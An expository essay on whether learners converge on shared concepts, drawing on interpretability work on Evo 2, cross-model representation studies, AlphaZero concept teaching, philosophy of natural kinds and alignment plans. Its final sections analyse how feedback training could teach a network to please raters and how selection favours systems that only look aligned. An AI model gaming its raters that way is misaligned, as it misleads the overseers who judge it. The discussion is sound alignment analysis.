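Evo 2 is a language model that learned to predict the next letter of DNA instead of the next word. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that it learned from 9 trillion letters. The DNA came from bacteria, the viruses that infect them, plants and animals, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) reports that the twenty-sixth layer of the 7-billion-parameter version represents each letter in its context with 4,096 numbers.

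Each of these numbers is hard to interpret alone because it usually plays a part in several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an encoder that turns each pattern of activity into the strengths of many features, most of them zero, and a decoder that is trained to rebuild the original pattern from the few active features.

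Suppose a network used only two numbers to represent three things: (1, 0) for the start of a gene, (0, 1) for viral DNA and (0.7, 0.7) for a repeated sequence. If its activity at some DNA letter is (2.1, 2.1), this could mean a gene start and viral DNA, each with strength 2.1, or a repeat with strength 3. Both explanations rebuild the activity exactly, but the autoencoder's training favors the repeat because it needs only one feature. The autoencoder can find more features than the network has numbers because its method relies on only a few being present at once.

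The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers compare where each one is active with sites that biologists have already labelled. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) did this for a small DNA model, using sites on chromosome 14 where gene-controlling proteins attach to the DNA. A feature counted as active at a letter if its strength passed 0.15. Suppose a feature is active at 16 letters and 12 of them lie in a 20-letter site. Its precision is 12/16, or 0.75, and its recall is 12/20, or 0.6. The usual combined score, F1, is 0.67.

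The interpretability company Goodfire trained an autoencoder on layer 26 of the DNA model Evo 2. Some of the autoencoder's features respond to coding sequences, the stretches of DNA that specify proteins, and others to promoters, where a cell starts copying a gene. In protein models, the same method has found thousands of features that match binding sites, recurring shapes and functional units, according to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026).

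This is good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Nobody told Evo 2 what a gene is, and biologists reached the concept largely through experiments on living things, which were not in the model's training data. But people did choose the genomes, and the model's features match biologists' concepts less exactly than their labels suggest. One feature responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on a new set of genomes. It marked the prophages cleanly in some, but in others it was noisy or active in unrelated places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, it scored 0.636, against 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2 for the purpose.

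### Models of molecules and materials

If the world favours certain concepts, models of the same matter should also represent it in similar ways. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models read a molecule as a string of characters, others used the positions of its atoms, and a few were ordinary language models. The main measure of similarity was a version of CKA that counts only nearby items.

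Models that read molecules as strings agreed with models that used atomic positions more closely than any vision model was then known to agree with a language model. The strings record which atoms are bonded but not the molecule's shape. The molecules in this test were small and close to their most stable shapes, so the bonds largely determined the shape and the two kinds of input shared most of their information. Protein models that read sequences and those that read structures agreed nearly twice as strongly as the best pairs of models for small molecules.

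Edamadaka and colleagues also looked at models that predict a material's energy from its atoms. The more accurate a model was, the more its representations resembled those of the most accurate model.

However, shared training data could explain much of this agreement. Models with different designs that learned from the same dataset agreed more than models with the same design that learned from different datasets. Most of the materials models also learned from energies calculated with versions of PBE, an approximation to quantum mechanics. MACE-OFF, an accurate model of small molecules, didn't resemble the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it settled on a solution that doesn't generalise. But it also learned from a different database, made with a different approximation, so the mismatch may instead show how much of the other models' agreement depends on common sources.

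Most of the models had been trained on materials, and Edamadaka and colleagues also tested them on larger, more varied molecules unlike their training data. On familiar materials, the weak models' representations differed from one another. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models did badly, yet they represented almost the same information, and models with similar designs had the most similar representations. The researchers conclude that the models fell back on what their designs could represent and lost details that matter for such molecules.

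The measures that compare whole layouts showed more agreement on the molecules the models handled least well, although agreement about near neighbours was higher on the familiar materials. Usama and Chang's language models also agreed more on hard problems than on easy ones. A high similarity score can therefore mean either that two models have captured something real or that they have missed the same things.

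### Models of the sky

Astronomers can check what a model has learned against quantities they measure independently. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 families of networks on galaxies observed by different instruments. One telescope recorded mostly visible light, the James Webb Space Telescope recorded infrared, and a third instrument recorded spectra, which show how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Nearly all the networks had learned from everyday photographs or text, and they received no further training.

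Researchers fitted linear formulas to predict three properties of 45,000 galaxies from a network's activity: redshift (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light), the total mass of its stars, and how fast it forms new stars for its size. Larger networks generally predicted these better. Networks that predicted them better also placed more of the same galaxies near each other, including when one network was given images and the other spectra. Similarity in the overall layout of the galaxies, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), showed almost no such trend. This matches the weaker hypothesis of Gröger and colleagues, that networks converge only on neighbourhoods.

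Agreement rose with network size in only 9 of 27 comparisons for the DINOv3 networks, compared with 51 of 69 for the other families. The smaller DINOv3 networks had been trained to imitate one large DINOv3 network, and the larger ones among them resembled it more and everything else less. What a network is trained to imitate can therefore affect its agreement with other networks more than its size does.

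*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether, when two sets of representations agree on which galaxies are neighbours, a formula that reads a galaxy's redshift from one also works on the other. The study covered 36 networks, and in all 139 comparisons between sky surveys, some layer agreed on neighbours more than expected by chance. Shuffling the galaxies so that the pairs no longer matched reduced the agreement to about zero.

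The redshift formulas failed when Duraphe and colleagues applied them to the other survey. Within one survey, their average R² was 0.50, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. On the other survey, every R² was negative, with a median of −1.43, so the formulas did worse than guessing the average.

For example, suppose network A places galaxies along a horizontal line in order of redshift, and network B places them in the same order along a vertical line. Every galaxy has the same neighbours in both, so the nearest-neighbour score is 1. But a formula based on horizontal position gives the same answer for every galaxy in B.

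This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to use one survey's tools on another, but it matters less for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The formulas worked within each survey, so both sets of representations contain information about redshift. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems guarantee only that one learner's latent can be calculated from another's, and anyone who knew how A and B were rotated could do this calculation. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately allowed no such translation in this test. When they fitted one between images and spectra, galaxy matching improved but was still poor, about as good as ranking the right galaxy 26th every time.

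Agreement about neighbours was also a poor guide to physics in other ways. In all eight comparisons, the network layer that best matched galaxies across surveys predicted brightness, colour and size worse than the layer chosen using known values of these properties. Networks that agreed more predicted brightness better, but not the apparent size of galaxies in the infrared images.

The agreement also largely survived when the effects of brightness, colour and redshift were removed. Borrell and colleagues had found that removing the directions for their three properties lowered agreement in all 21 pairs they tested, while removing random directions didn't. So familiar physics accounts for some of what the networks share, but much of it is still unidentified. It could be something important about galaxies, or just the angle at which each galaxy happens to be tilted on the sky, which would look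 the same to every telescope.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. People can see a chessboard, but no human chose the games AlphaZero learned from, and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person. It still acquired human chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many of them can be calculated accurately from the network's activity.

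Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They started with positions where a stronger and a weaker version of the program chose different moves, because the stronger version had presumably learned something about those positions that the weaker one hadn't.

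Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and picks the most promising. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one line of play because some concept is more present in it, or sometimes less present, as when a plan avoids losing a piece. They also assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activity. A direction is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer, that turns the activity for any position into a single measure of the concept's strength. For each plan, they searched for a list of weights that gave the chosen line a higher strength than the rejected lines at every step. Many lists could meet this condition, so they took the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to use few of the numbers.

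The method was tested on labelled human concepts. For concepts about which pieces are on the board, the inequalities held in 95% to 99% of new cases, depending on the layer. For concepts used by Stockfish, another chess program, they held in about 75%.

The search produced far more candidates than anyone could study, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- **Can another network learn it?** They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. The concept passed if this helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
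- **Is it missing from human games?** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. A concept passed if they could rebuild its list of weights more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

The novelty filter measures what people play, which may not include everything they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it as too risky against a human opponent.

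Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then worked on three or four concepts each, without being told what the concepts were. They tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
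|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one concept they learned, White moves a bishop to tempt Black into pushing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pushed pawn exposes Black's king, so White can later give up the queen and still have the better position. If Black hasn't pushed the pawn, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

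The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) also describes a failure with a concept that involved gaining space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because they had only four participants. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain at seven standard errors. But the counts by concept imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is less than three standard errors. It is still unlikely to be pure luck. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's strange solutions, the grandmasters may simply have started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues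 raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for such moves all the time. A control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines on unrelated concepts would have settled the question.

The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, and they taught these to people who already shared most of the program's concepts of attack, defence and space, so each new one was a small step.

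AlphaZero and its human opponents see the same board under the same rules, so differences in senses or resolution can't explain why their concepts differ. Schut and colleagues suggest that differences in goals and computing power do. AlphaZero assumes a perfect opponent and gains nothing by winning quickly. A human player gets tired, runs short of time and faces opponents who make mistakes, so a simple position may be worth more than a slightly better but complicated one.

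### Predictive signals that people can't see

Some networks use signals that experts can't find even when they know the signals exist. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists can't do. Given chest X-rays from two patients of different races, the networks could tell which was which between 91% and 99% of the time. Body-mass index and the patients' diseases predicted race only slightly better than chance. The networks still succeeded after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that people could no longer tell they were X-rays.

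The networks didn't discover race as a concept, because the researchers supplied the labels. Nobody has fully explained what cue the networks use to recognize it. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays*, found that part of the cue comes from how hospitals take and process the images, which people could learn to look for.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents the best-known argument that networks rely on features invisible to people. Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of a photograph of, for example, a dog until a network classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although people still saw a dog, and repeated this for a whole dataset. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures then classified 63% of unaltered photographs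 correctly, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. The invisible patterns must therefore occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify cats.

Ilyas and colleagues also argued that a picture altered to fool one network often fools others because different networks learn the same features, which people cannot perceive. In this case, the networks converge with each other but not with people.

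Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these invisible features were useful to networks that learn from labels but much less useful to self-supervised ones. Visible features were useful to both. The invisible features therefore seem to depend on the training objective, so they are poor candidates for abstractions that any capable learner would acquire.

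### The features that nobody counts

These examples don't show how common each outcome is, because researchers usually start from human labels. When they score a model's features against known binding sites, they rarely report the features that don't match. Many papers could therefore report familiar concepts even if most of the features in their models were unfamiliar.

Researchers could report what share of features has no label, but that share depends on who does the labelling. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* trained new autoencoders on Evo 2's activity, in sizes from 2,048 to 32,768 features, and compared the features they learned with 15 features of known biological relevance. With a list that short, nearly every learned feature would have to go unlabelled.

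The protein model ESMC has an autoencoder with 16,384 features, and agents built on GPT-5 wrote a biological description for every one. Eleven named categories, such as binding sites, recurring shapes and membrane proteins, account for 16,113 of them. These labels may overstate how many features match familiar concepts, because a language model asked to describe a feature will nearly always produce a description, and it will use the concepts in its own training text. For example, if a feature is active in 200 proteins and 60 of them bind zinc, "zinc binding" is a reasonable guess but leaves 140 proteins unexplained. A fair test would hide some proteins from the agents and check whether the description predicts where the feature is active in them.

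A high unlabelled share wouldn't prove that a model has unfamiliar concepts either. An unlabelled feature may be an accident of the autoencoder's training, a fragment of a known concept, or familiar biology missing from the database. A labelled feature can also hide something new, as the prophage feature might in the genomes where it is active in the wrong places. The autoencoder also never rebuilds a network's activity perfectly, and nobody counts what it leaves out. The share of unfamiliar concepts could therefore be higher or lower than the unlabelled share.

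Researchers can study a feature without starting from a label. They can change its strength and see how the model's output changes, as *From Input to Output* describes. They can also use *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, to check whether the feature predicts laboratory measurements. *Genome-Factory* describes this part of the library as an initial step "rather than a fully validated tool for biological discovery".

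The most useful test of the natural abstraction hypothesis would be to look for the same unlabelled feature in several models with different designs, training data and objectives. A feature that kept turning up and improved the models' predictions would probably reflect something in the world, even if people had no name for it. Researchers could then try to teach such features to biologists, as Schut and colleagues did with chess grandmasters, but include the ones that look hard to learn, which that study discarded.

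## Do the conditions leave the hypothesis with anything to say?

Finding the same feature in many different kinds of model would support the hypothesis. But whenever two learners fail to match, defenders can attribute the mismatch to differences in their data, goals, resolution or senses. Each explanation is reasonable, though together they may mean that no mismatch could count against the hypothesis.

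*Abstractions are not Natural*, the essay in which the pixel game first appeared, makes this objection. Its author goes through cases of learners with different concepts and argues that a defender of the hypothesis would add a condition each time rather than accept the case as a refutation. By the end, the hypothesis predicts convergence only for learners with similar senses, environments, physical constraints and goals. The author warns that this comes close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", which predicts shared concepts only for systems that "are exactly the same in every respect". The author thinks that when learners agree, it is almost entirely because they are alike.

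The author also challenges defenders of the hypothesis to name any abstraction, and offers to design a learner that lacks it. Commenters suggested the counting numbers, being underwater, being empty or full, atoms and food. The author could probably design such a learner for each suggestion. For example, a learner that perceived only a uniform fog would have nothing to count. But the hypothesis is about "a wide variety" of learners, so one specially built exception per concept doesn't refute it, just as penguins don't refute the claim that most birds fly.

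"Similar" also allows for differences between learners. If two learners with very different goals still shared most of their concepts, that would be a substantial discovery. So the conditional hypothesis is trivial only if small differences between learners destroy the agreement.

### What Wentworth accepts

Wentworth accepts only one of the four conditions outright, that learners must deal with mostly the same environment. He says learners with different senses need greater abilities before they converge. He also says that goals and constraints don't have to match at all, and that a failure to converge when they differ is "one of the most canonical things" that would falsify the hypothesis.

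This version is far from trivial, but it applies only if the learner's goals and constraints push it towards general-purpose abilities and it actually acquires them. Wentworth adds that a fully general learner must be able to use nearly all the natural abstractions in its environment. If that is what "general" means, general learners share abstractions by definition. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to measure generality without looking at concepts, perhaps by the range of tasks a system can do. Richens and colleagues use a measure of this kind in their theorem, rating agents by how often they succeed at long goals.

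Wentworth expects narrower or weaker learners to use subsets of the same natural abstractions, but that alone does not guarantee that two such learners will agree much. If there were 1,000 natural abstractions and two learners each picked up 100 at random, they would share about ten.

### Gaps between concepts

Wentworth thinks the hypothesis makes a prediction even for weak learners. If the set of natural abstractions is discrete, as he claims, researchers shouldn't find learners spread along a continuum of slightly different concepts.

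Suppose two robots clear rocks from two fields, and each has a concept of "heavy" that covers the rocks it can't lift. The first robot can lift up to 5 kg, and the second is stronger. In one field, rock weights are spread evenly from 0 to 10 kg. In the other, half the rocks weigh 0 to 2 kg and half weigh 8 to 10 kg, spread evenly within each group.

| Most the second robot can lift | Rocks the robots classify alike, even field | Rocks the robots classify alike, clumped field |
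|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 100% | 100% |
| 6 kg | 90% | 100% |
| 8 kg | 70% | 100% |
| 9 kg | 60% | 75% |
| 10 kg | 50% | 50% |

In the even field, each extra kilogram of strength lowers agreement by 10 points. In the clumped field, robots of quite different strengths have exactly the same concept until the stronger one can lift rocks from the heavier group. Discreteness is therefore a claim about the world that could be false. If true, it would explain why learners that are only roughly similar can agree completely. An experimenter who compared only the weakest and strongest robots couldn't tell the two fields apart.

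Parts of the real world resemble the clumped field. Chemists classify elements by atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall reports the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that early chemists might have used atomic weight as well if they had cared more about the speed of reactions. They would have drawn finer distinctions but still found distinct types, because a nucleus contains whole numbers of protons and neutrons. Franklin-Hall adds that scientists who cared only about how materials behave in a centrifuge might have sorted them by density. Density has no such steps, because mixing two liquids can give values in between.

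Colour is another awkward case because, as Vosgerau (2024) points out in *Ecological Empiricism*, human colour concepts don't correspond to particular wavelengths. They also reflect how the eye and brain work, so one patch can look different against different backgrounds. A defender could answer that colours as people see them are not natural abstractions, but then the hypothesis would exclude a very common set of human concepts. The discreteness claim is probably true of some domains and false of others, and nobody has shown that it holds for most of the concepts people use.

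### Cheap compared with what?

Wentworth expects capable learners to use natural abstractions because modelling every detail takes a lot of computation. A summary that doesn't fit the world also saves computation, but it leads to mistakes. He holds that reasoning must use natural abstractions to be both efficient and correct, although different learners may use different ones.

This is a good argument that learners will use some abstractions, but a weaker one that they will use the same abstractions, because almost any summary takes far fewer resources than using none. A system of 100 parts, each on or off, has about 10^30 possible states. If a learner divides the parts into ten groups of ten and records only whether most of each group are on, about 1,000 states remain. But there are more than 10^85 ways to divide the parts like this, and each leaves the same number of states.

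The rest of the selection among groupings has to depend on correctness. Most groupings would predict badly, and in a system with clear structure one might predict much better than the others. But correctness also comes in degrees. Dennett's two gamblers both got rich from different patterns in the same data. One commenter proposed treating the resources a concept requires as a matter of degree. Many concepts would require few resources for most learners, though a concept could require few for one learner and many for another. The strong form of the hypothesis would add that there are sharp steps between concepts that require few resources and those that require many. Wentworth preferred his own description, but the commenter's version is easier to test.

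### Is it the world or the mind?

Another commenter read the hypothesis as the claim that living in the same world does more to help people understand one another than having similar minds does. This claim isn't trivial even if convergence needs all four conditions.

The commenter's reason resembles Wentworth's argument about goals that arrive late. A few levers in an environment control a lot of what happens in the long run, so learners with very different long-term goals will want the same levers. This would also make the subsets overlap more. If 50 of each learner's 100 abstractions were about levers that everyone needs, the two learners would share about 53 abstractions instead of ten.

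The evidence from neural networks is mixed. Untrained language models closely resemble one another, which favours shared design as the explanation. Among models of materials, shared training data mattered more than shared design, although sharing a dataset is not the same as sharing a world.

### Useful for which purpose?

The levers argument, like the argument from cost, relies on some summaries being more useful than others. Soto doubts that usefulness alone can pick out a set of summaries, because you can call a summary useful only if you already care about what it helps you predict or control. A commenter had suggested that natural concepts are those that affect a surprisingly large part of the world, unlike the point in the United States with half the population on either side. Soto answered that this is circular. Counting how many things a summary is useful for doesn't help either,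 because you can construct just as many things for any other summary to be useful for.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", from 1955, illustrates this. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) calls an object grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Suppose that a gem is either green or blue, and either observed before 2050 or not, with all four combinations equally likely. There are 14 yes-or-no questions that distinguish some of these combinations from others. Knowing whether the gem is green gives you information about the answer to ten of them, and so does knowing whether it is grue. If every question counts equally, green has no advantage over grue.

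Goodman's own puzzle was about prediction. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the next ones to be green. Calling "grue" complicated doesn't solve the puzzle, because if you start with "grue" and its partner "bleen", then "green" needs a complicated definition that includes a date.

The puzzle suggests a condition missing from the essay's four. A learner that projects green and a learner that projects grue could have the same senses, goals, memory and data up to 2050, and still expect different things afterwards. No amount of data from before 2050 can separate the two, although Wentworth has said that enough data should outweigh a learner's starting assumptions. The translation theorems don't apply to them either, because their predictions differ. Convergence therefore also needs learners that generalise in similar ways. This condition may be easy to meet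 in practice. A light sensor responds to wavelength and not to the date, so a machine would need a clock to apply "grue". But this reply depends on how people build sensors.

### An older argument about natural kinds

Philosophers have long argued about whether some categories, called natural kinds, belong to nature itself. Goodman thought that there are only relevant and irrelevant kinds, and Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, agrees that no useful class of natural ones exists. The critical essay is close to this position, since it traces shared concepts to similarities between the people or systems that share them. But it allows that an objective set of abstractions might exist and denies only that learners must adopt it. For example, general relativity may be the correct account of gravity, but an agent whose goals need only Newton's laws has no reason to learn it.

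Quine (1969), in an earlier paper also called *Natural Kinds*, responded to "grue" by appealing to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, after being rewarded for responding to a red circle, responds more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some built-in sense of which things are alike, it could never learn a habit. This supports the critics, since it means people agree partly because they are born with the same standard of similarity. But according to Franklin-Hall, Quine also thought that relying on natural kinds is a mark of an immature science. If sciences outgrow the standards their practitioners were born with, that is closer to Wentworth's view that differences in senses matter less as abilities grow.

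Wentworth's view is closest to that of Richard Boyd, who held that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that sustain one another. Ducks have webbed feet, flat bills and waterproof feathers, and shared ancestry and interbreeding keep these traits together. A natural latent similarly explains why many observations go together, and you can work it out from a few of them. But a latent needs only the statistical pattern, whereas Boyd's clusters also need something that holds the properties together. Boyd also described kinds as categories that fit people's practices to the causal structure of the world. On Franklin-Hall's reading, this means that people with different practices would have different natural kinds, but Wentworth expects such differences in practices to matter little among capable learners.

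John Dupré, a pluralist, thinks that many classifications are equally valid and that each suits a different project. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent. Soto's view that observers with different senses or goals may have different summaries is similar. So is Wentworth's view that learners use different subsets of the natural abstractions, since "predator" and "species" could both be in the full set. Unlike pluralists, Wentworth claims that this set has gaps and that any sufficiently general learner could use all of it.

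Soto also considered defining a natural abstraction as a good summary on average, for most observers and goals. Franklin-Hall's own theory is much the same. She calls natural kinds "categorical bottlenecks", categories that serve people and also a wide range of agents with other aims and abilities. She thinks our universe has such categories because features cluster together and one object can play many roles, so agents with very different purposes need the same classification. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* applies the same idea to machines, treating a concept as more natural the more learning algorithms favour it.

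If we average over every possible target with equal weight, green and grue come out equal, so someone has to decide which observers and goals count. Franklin-Hall accepts this. Her range of agents extends well beyond humans but is ultimately relative to us, so she claims only that natural kinds are fairly objective. Soto saw that we would learn little from the average if observers had very different abstractions.

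### How quickly do shared concepts disappear?

Alex Altair, who had a conversation that helped inspire *Abstractions are not Natural*, suggested measuring how fast learners lose shared concepts as they become less similar, instead of asking whether they must be similar. He proposed that small changes to a learner's goals would barely change its concepts, and that a large change in concepts would require exponentially different goals. Someone could always invent a goal that produced bizarre concepts, but it would have to be very contrived. The essay describes this approach as promising and reports finding no work like it.

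Suppose two learners start with 100 concepts in common. In a slow decline, the kind Altair had in mind, they might lose ten each time the difference between their goals grew tenfold, so they would lose only 30 if the difference became a thousand times larger. In a fast decline, they might lose ten each time the difference grew by the same fixed amount, and have nothing in common after ten such increases. A slow decline would mean that the conditions are loose and the hypothesis covers many learners, while a fast one would mean that only near-copies agree, as the essay claims.

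Wentworth's discreteness claim predicts a third shape, like that of the clumped field, in which agreement stays level while the learners grow apart and then drops as whole concepts disappear. A slow, smooth drift would support Altair's graded version but count against Wentworth's. Researchers would have to match concepts one at a time to tell the two apart, because an average similarity score could fall smoothly in either case.

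The four conditions are not equally easy to vary.

- **Constraints.** Researchers can change a network's size or memory in small steps, so this is the simplest test.
- **Senses.** They can blur images or remove bands of light bit by bit, much as Koepke and colleagues lengthened their captions in steps.
- **Environment.** Ramidi and Scharp suggest training models in simulated worlds whose underlying factors are known, then adding noise to one kind of input or reducing its coverage. Researchers could also change the share of objects that two worlds have in common. Both sides already expect agreement to fall here, so the result would mainly help to show how large the other effects are.
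- **Goals.** They can train networks on a blend of two objectives and shift the balance gradually. Wentworth's claim is most exposed here and on constraints, provided that every network in the test can do a wide range of tasks.

Differences in goals are also the hardest to measure, because there is no agreed unit for them, and a different choice of unit can make a fast decline in agreement look slow. One solution is to run the same set of learners twice, once in a world with strong regularities and once in a scrambled version of it. The differences between the learners are then the same in both runs, whatever the unit. If agreement fell just as fast in the structured world as in the scrambled one, the similarity of the learners would explain the agreement. If agreement lasted much longer in the structured world, the world's regularities would explain part of it.

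## Can alignment plans rest on a conditional version?

Plans for aligning AI need only the systems that developers actually build, rather than every capable learner, to share human concepts. Developers decide much of what those systems learn from. How much has to be shared depends on what a plan uses the concepts for.

Some alignment plans depend on the AI having the human concepts that people want to point to. Engineers who want a hospital system to protect patients need something inside it that corresponds to "patient". Other plans also depend on people learning concepts that the AI has and they don't. If the system recommends a drug because of a pattern in how atoms are arranged, a doctor can't check its reasoning without learning what the pattern is.

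### What extra senses put at risk

The camera example shows why these needs can be met separately. Suppose people see an object's brightness and hue, and an AI studies the same objects with one of three cameras. Brightness, hue and heat are again independent and carry 1 bit each.

| What the AI's camera records | Left to learn about people's concepts, given the AI's | Left to learn about the AI's concepts, given people's |
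|---|---|---|
| Brightness and hue | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Brightness, hue and heat | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Brightness and heat | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Giving the AI a sense of heat doesn't make it harder for people to point to their own concepts, but it does give them something new to understand. Ten more senses of this kind would raise the last column of the middle row to 11 bits and leave the other column at zero. People lose the ability to point to their concepts only when a new sense replaces one that the AI shared with them.

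Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorems fit this picture because they allow each learner to have further observables on which the two disagree. Human concepts that are natural latents over things both people and the AI observe can therefore still be worked out from whatever the AI uses to explain those things. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same reasoning to check that a concept will survive in a future theory, as Newtonian gravity survives within general relativity. An AI with more data than people is in much the same position as the future theory.

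However, extra data can still push out human concepts in practice. A network with limited memory might ignore hue if its task rewards attention to heat, even though its camera records both. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post on his disagreements with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks accuracy could have a similar effect, because any system with much lower prediction error than people must use very different concepts. Such a system could still understand people well by modelling their flawed picture of the world as one more fact about them.

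Working out a human concept from an AI's concepts may also take an enormous calculation. Wentworth's example is an AI that models everything as quantum fields. Its model includes people, so it contains all the information about their concepts, but the AI doesn't reason with those concepts. Anyone giving it an instruction about a company would have to describe the company in terms of quantum fields. Wentworth doesn't expect real systems to work like this, because no computer could do the calculations, but the example shows that an AI can predict people perfectly and still be very hard to instruct.

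### Hoping that training finds the right concept

The most optimistic plan relies on ordinary training. In Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), a network first learns to predict a large body of data. In doing so, it forms a simple internal representation of human values, much as networks trained without labels have developed a single neuron or direction that tracks the concept "tree". Developers then train it on feedback about what people want, and it learns to use the representation it already has.

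Feedback only approximates what people want. Suppose human raters prefer accurate answers but also give extra credit to confident ones. Two rules then fit their ratings fairly well, "give people what they want" and "give raters what they will approve". If the rules differ in 5% of cases, 20 ratings will contain about one such case, which the network could treat as noise. In 20,000 ratings there will be about 1,000, all favouring confident answers. The plan works only if the feedback is good enough for the network to learn human values but too poor for it to learn how the raters judge. Wentworth says it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

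He gave a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. If they did, he gave the rest of the plan a 10–20% chance of working. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, which matches his overall estimate of about 10%. He put the chance of long-term success at about half that. He later said that the 70% referred to the things people care about, and raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

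This plan needs three of the conditions to hold at least roughly. The AI must learn from data in which human wishes matter, be trained to predict a wide range of things, and observe the world finely enough to tell one person or action from another. Its senses matter less, because text carries a lot of information about what people want. The large language models of 2026 meet these conditions quite well because they first learn from an enormous range of human writing, whereas a model trained only on DNA doesn't meet them.

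The weak point is the feedback. Leading developers now follow this first stage with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The more feedback a system receives, the better it can learn the quirks of the process that produces the feedback. Similarly, Wentworth expected failure to come mainly from developers keeping the systems that seem to work, which selects for systems that look aligned. Both problems can arise even if the AI has human concepts.

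### Pointing a search at the concept

If training can't be trusted to select the right concept, engineers could select it by hand. Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) calls this retargeting the search. Many AI systems might contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. Engineers would find this process and the AI's internal concept for what they want, then make that concept the goal of the search.

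The plan assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and a search that accepts new goals. Wentworth thinks that concepts such as "what the user intends" are easier targets than "human values". He also expects engineers to write the target in terms of the AI's own concepts rather than find it ready-made.

Of the four conditions, tasks matter most here. Critics in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* argue that an efficient search depends on shortcuts that suit one goal. The chess program Stockfish can look up perfect play for positions with few pieces left, but its tables are built for winning, so they would be useless to a player who wanted to own as many pawns as possible. Similarly, an AI retargeted at human wishes might have the right concept of those wishes but no efficient way to fulfil them.

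Wentworth answers that many good shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the exit is easy to calculate because it ignores the walls, and it is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also notes that people constantly take on new objectives. The same employee may have to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and then draw up a guest list.

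One critic agrees but replies that people are much better at some goals than others. For example, they could devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they would be worse at it than at competing for status. He thinks the gap between a retargeted system and its rivals could be as large as the gap between today's neural networks and the methods they replaced. Another participant expects so little competition that an inefficient system would be good enough, especially if engineers could retarget every relevant AI, but neither of them measured how large the gap would be.

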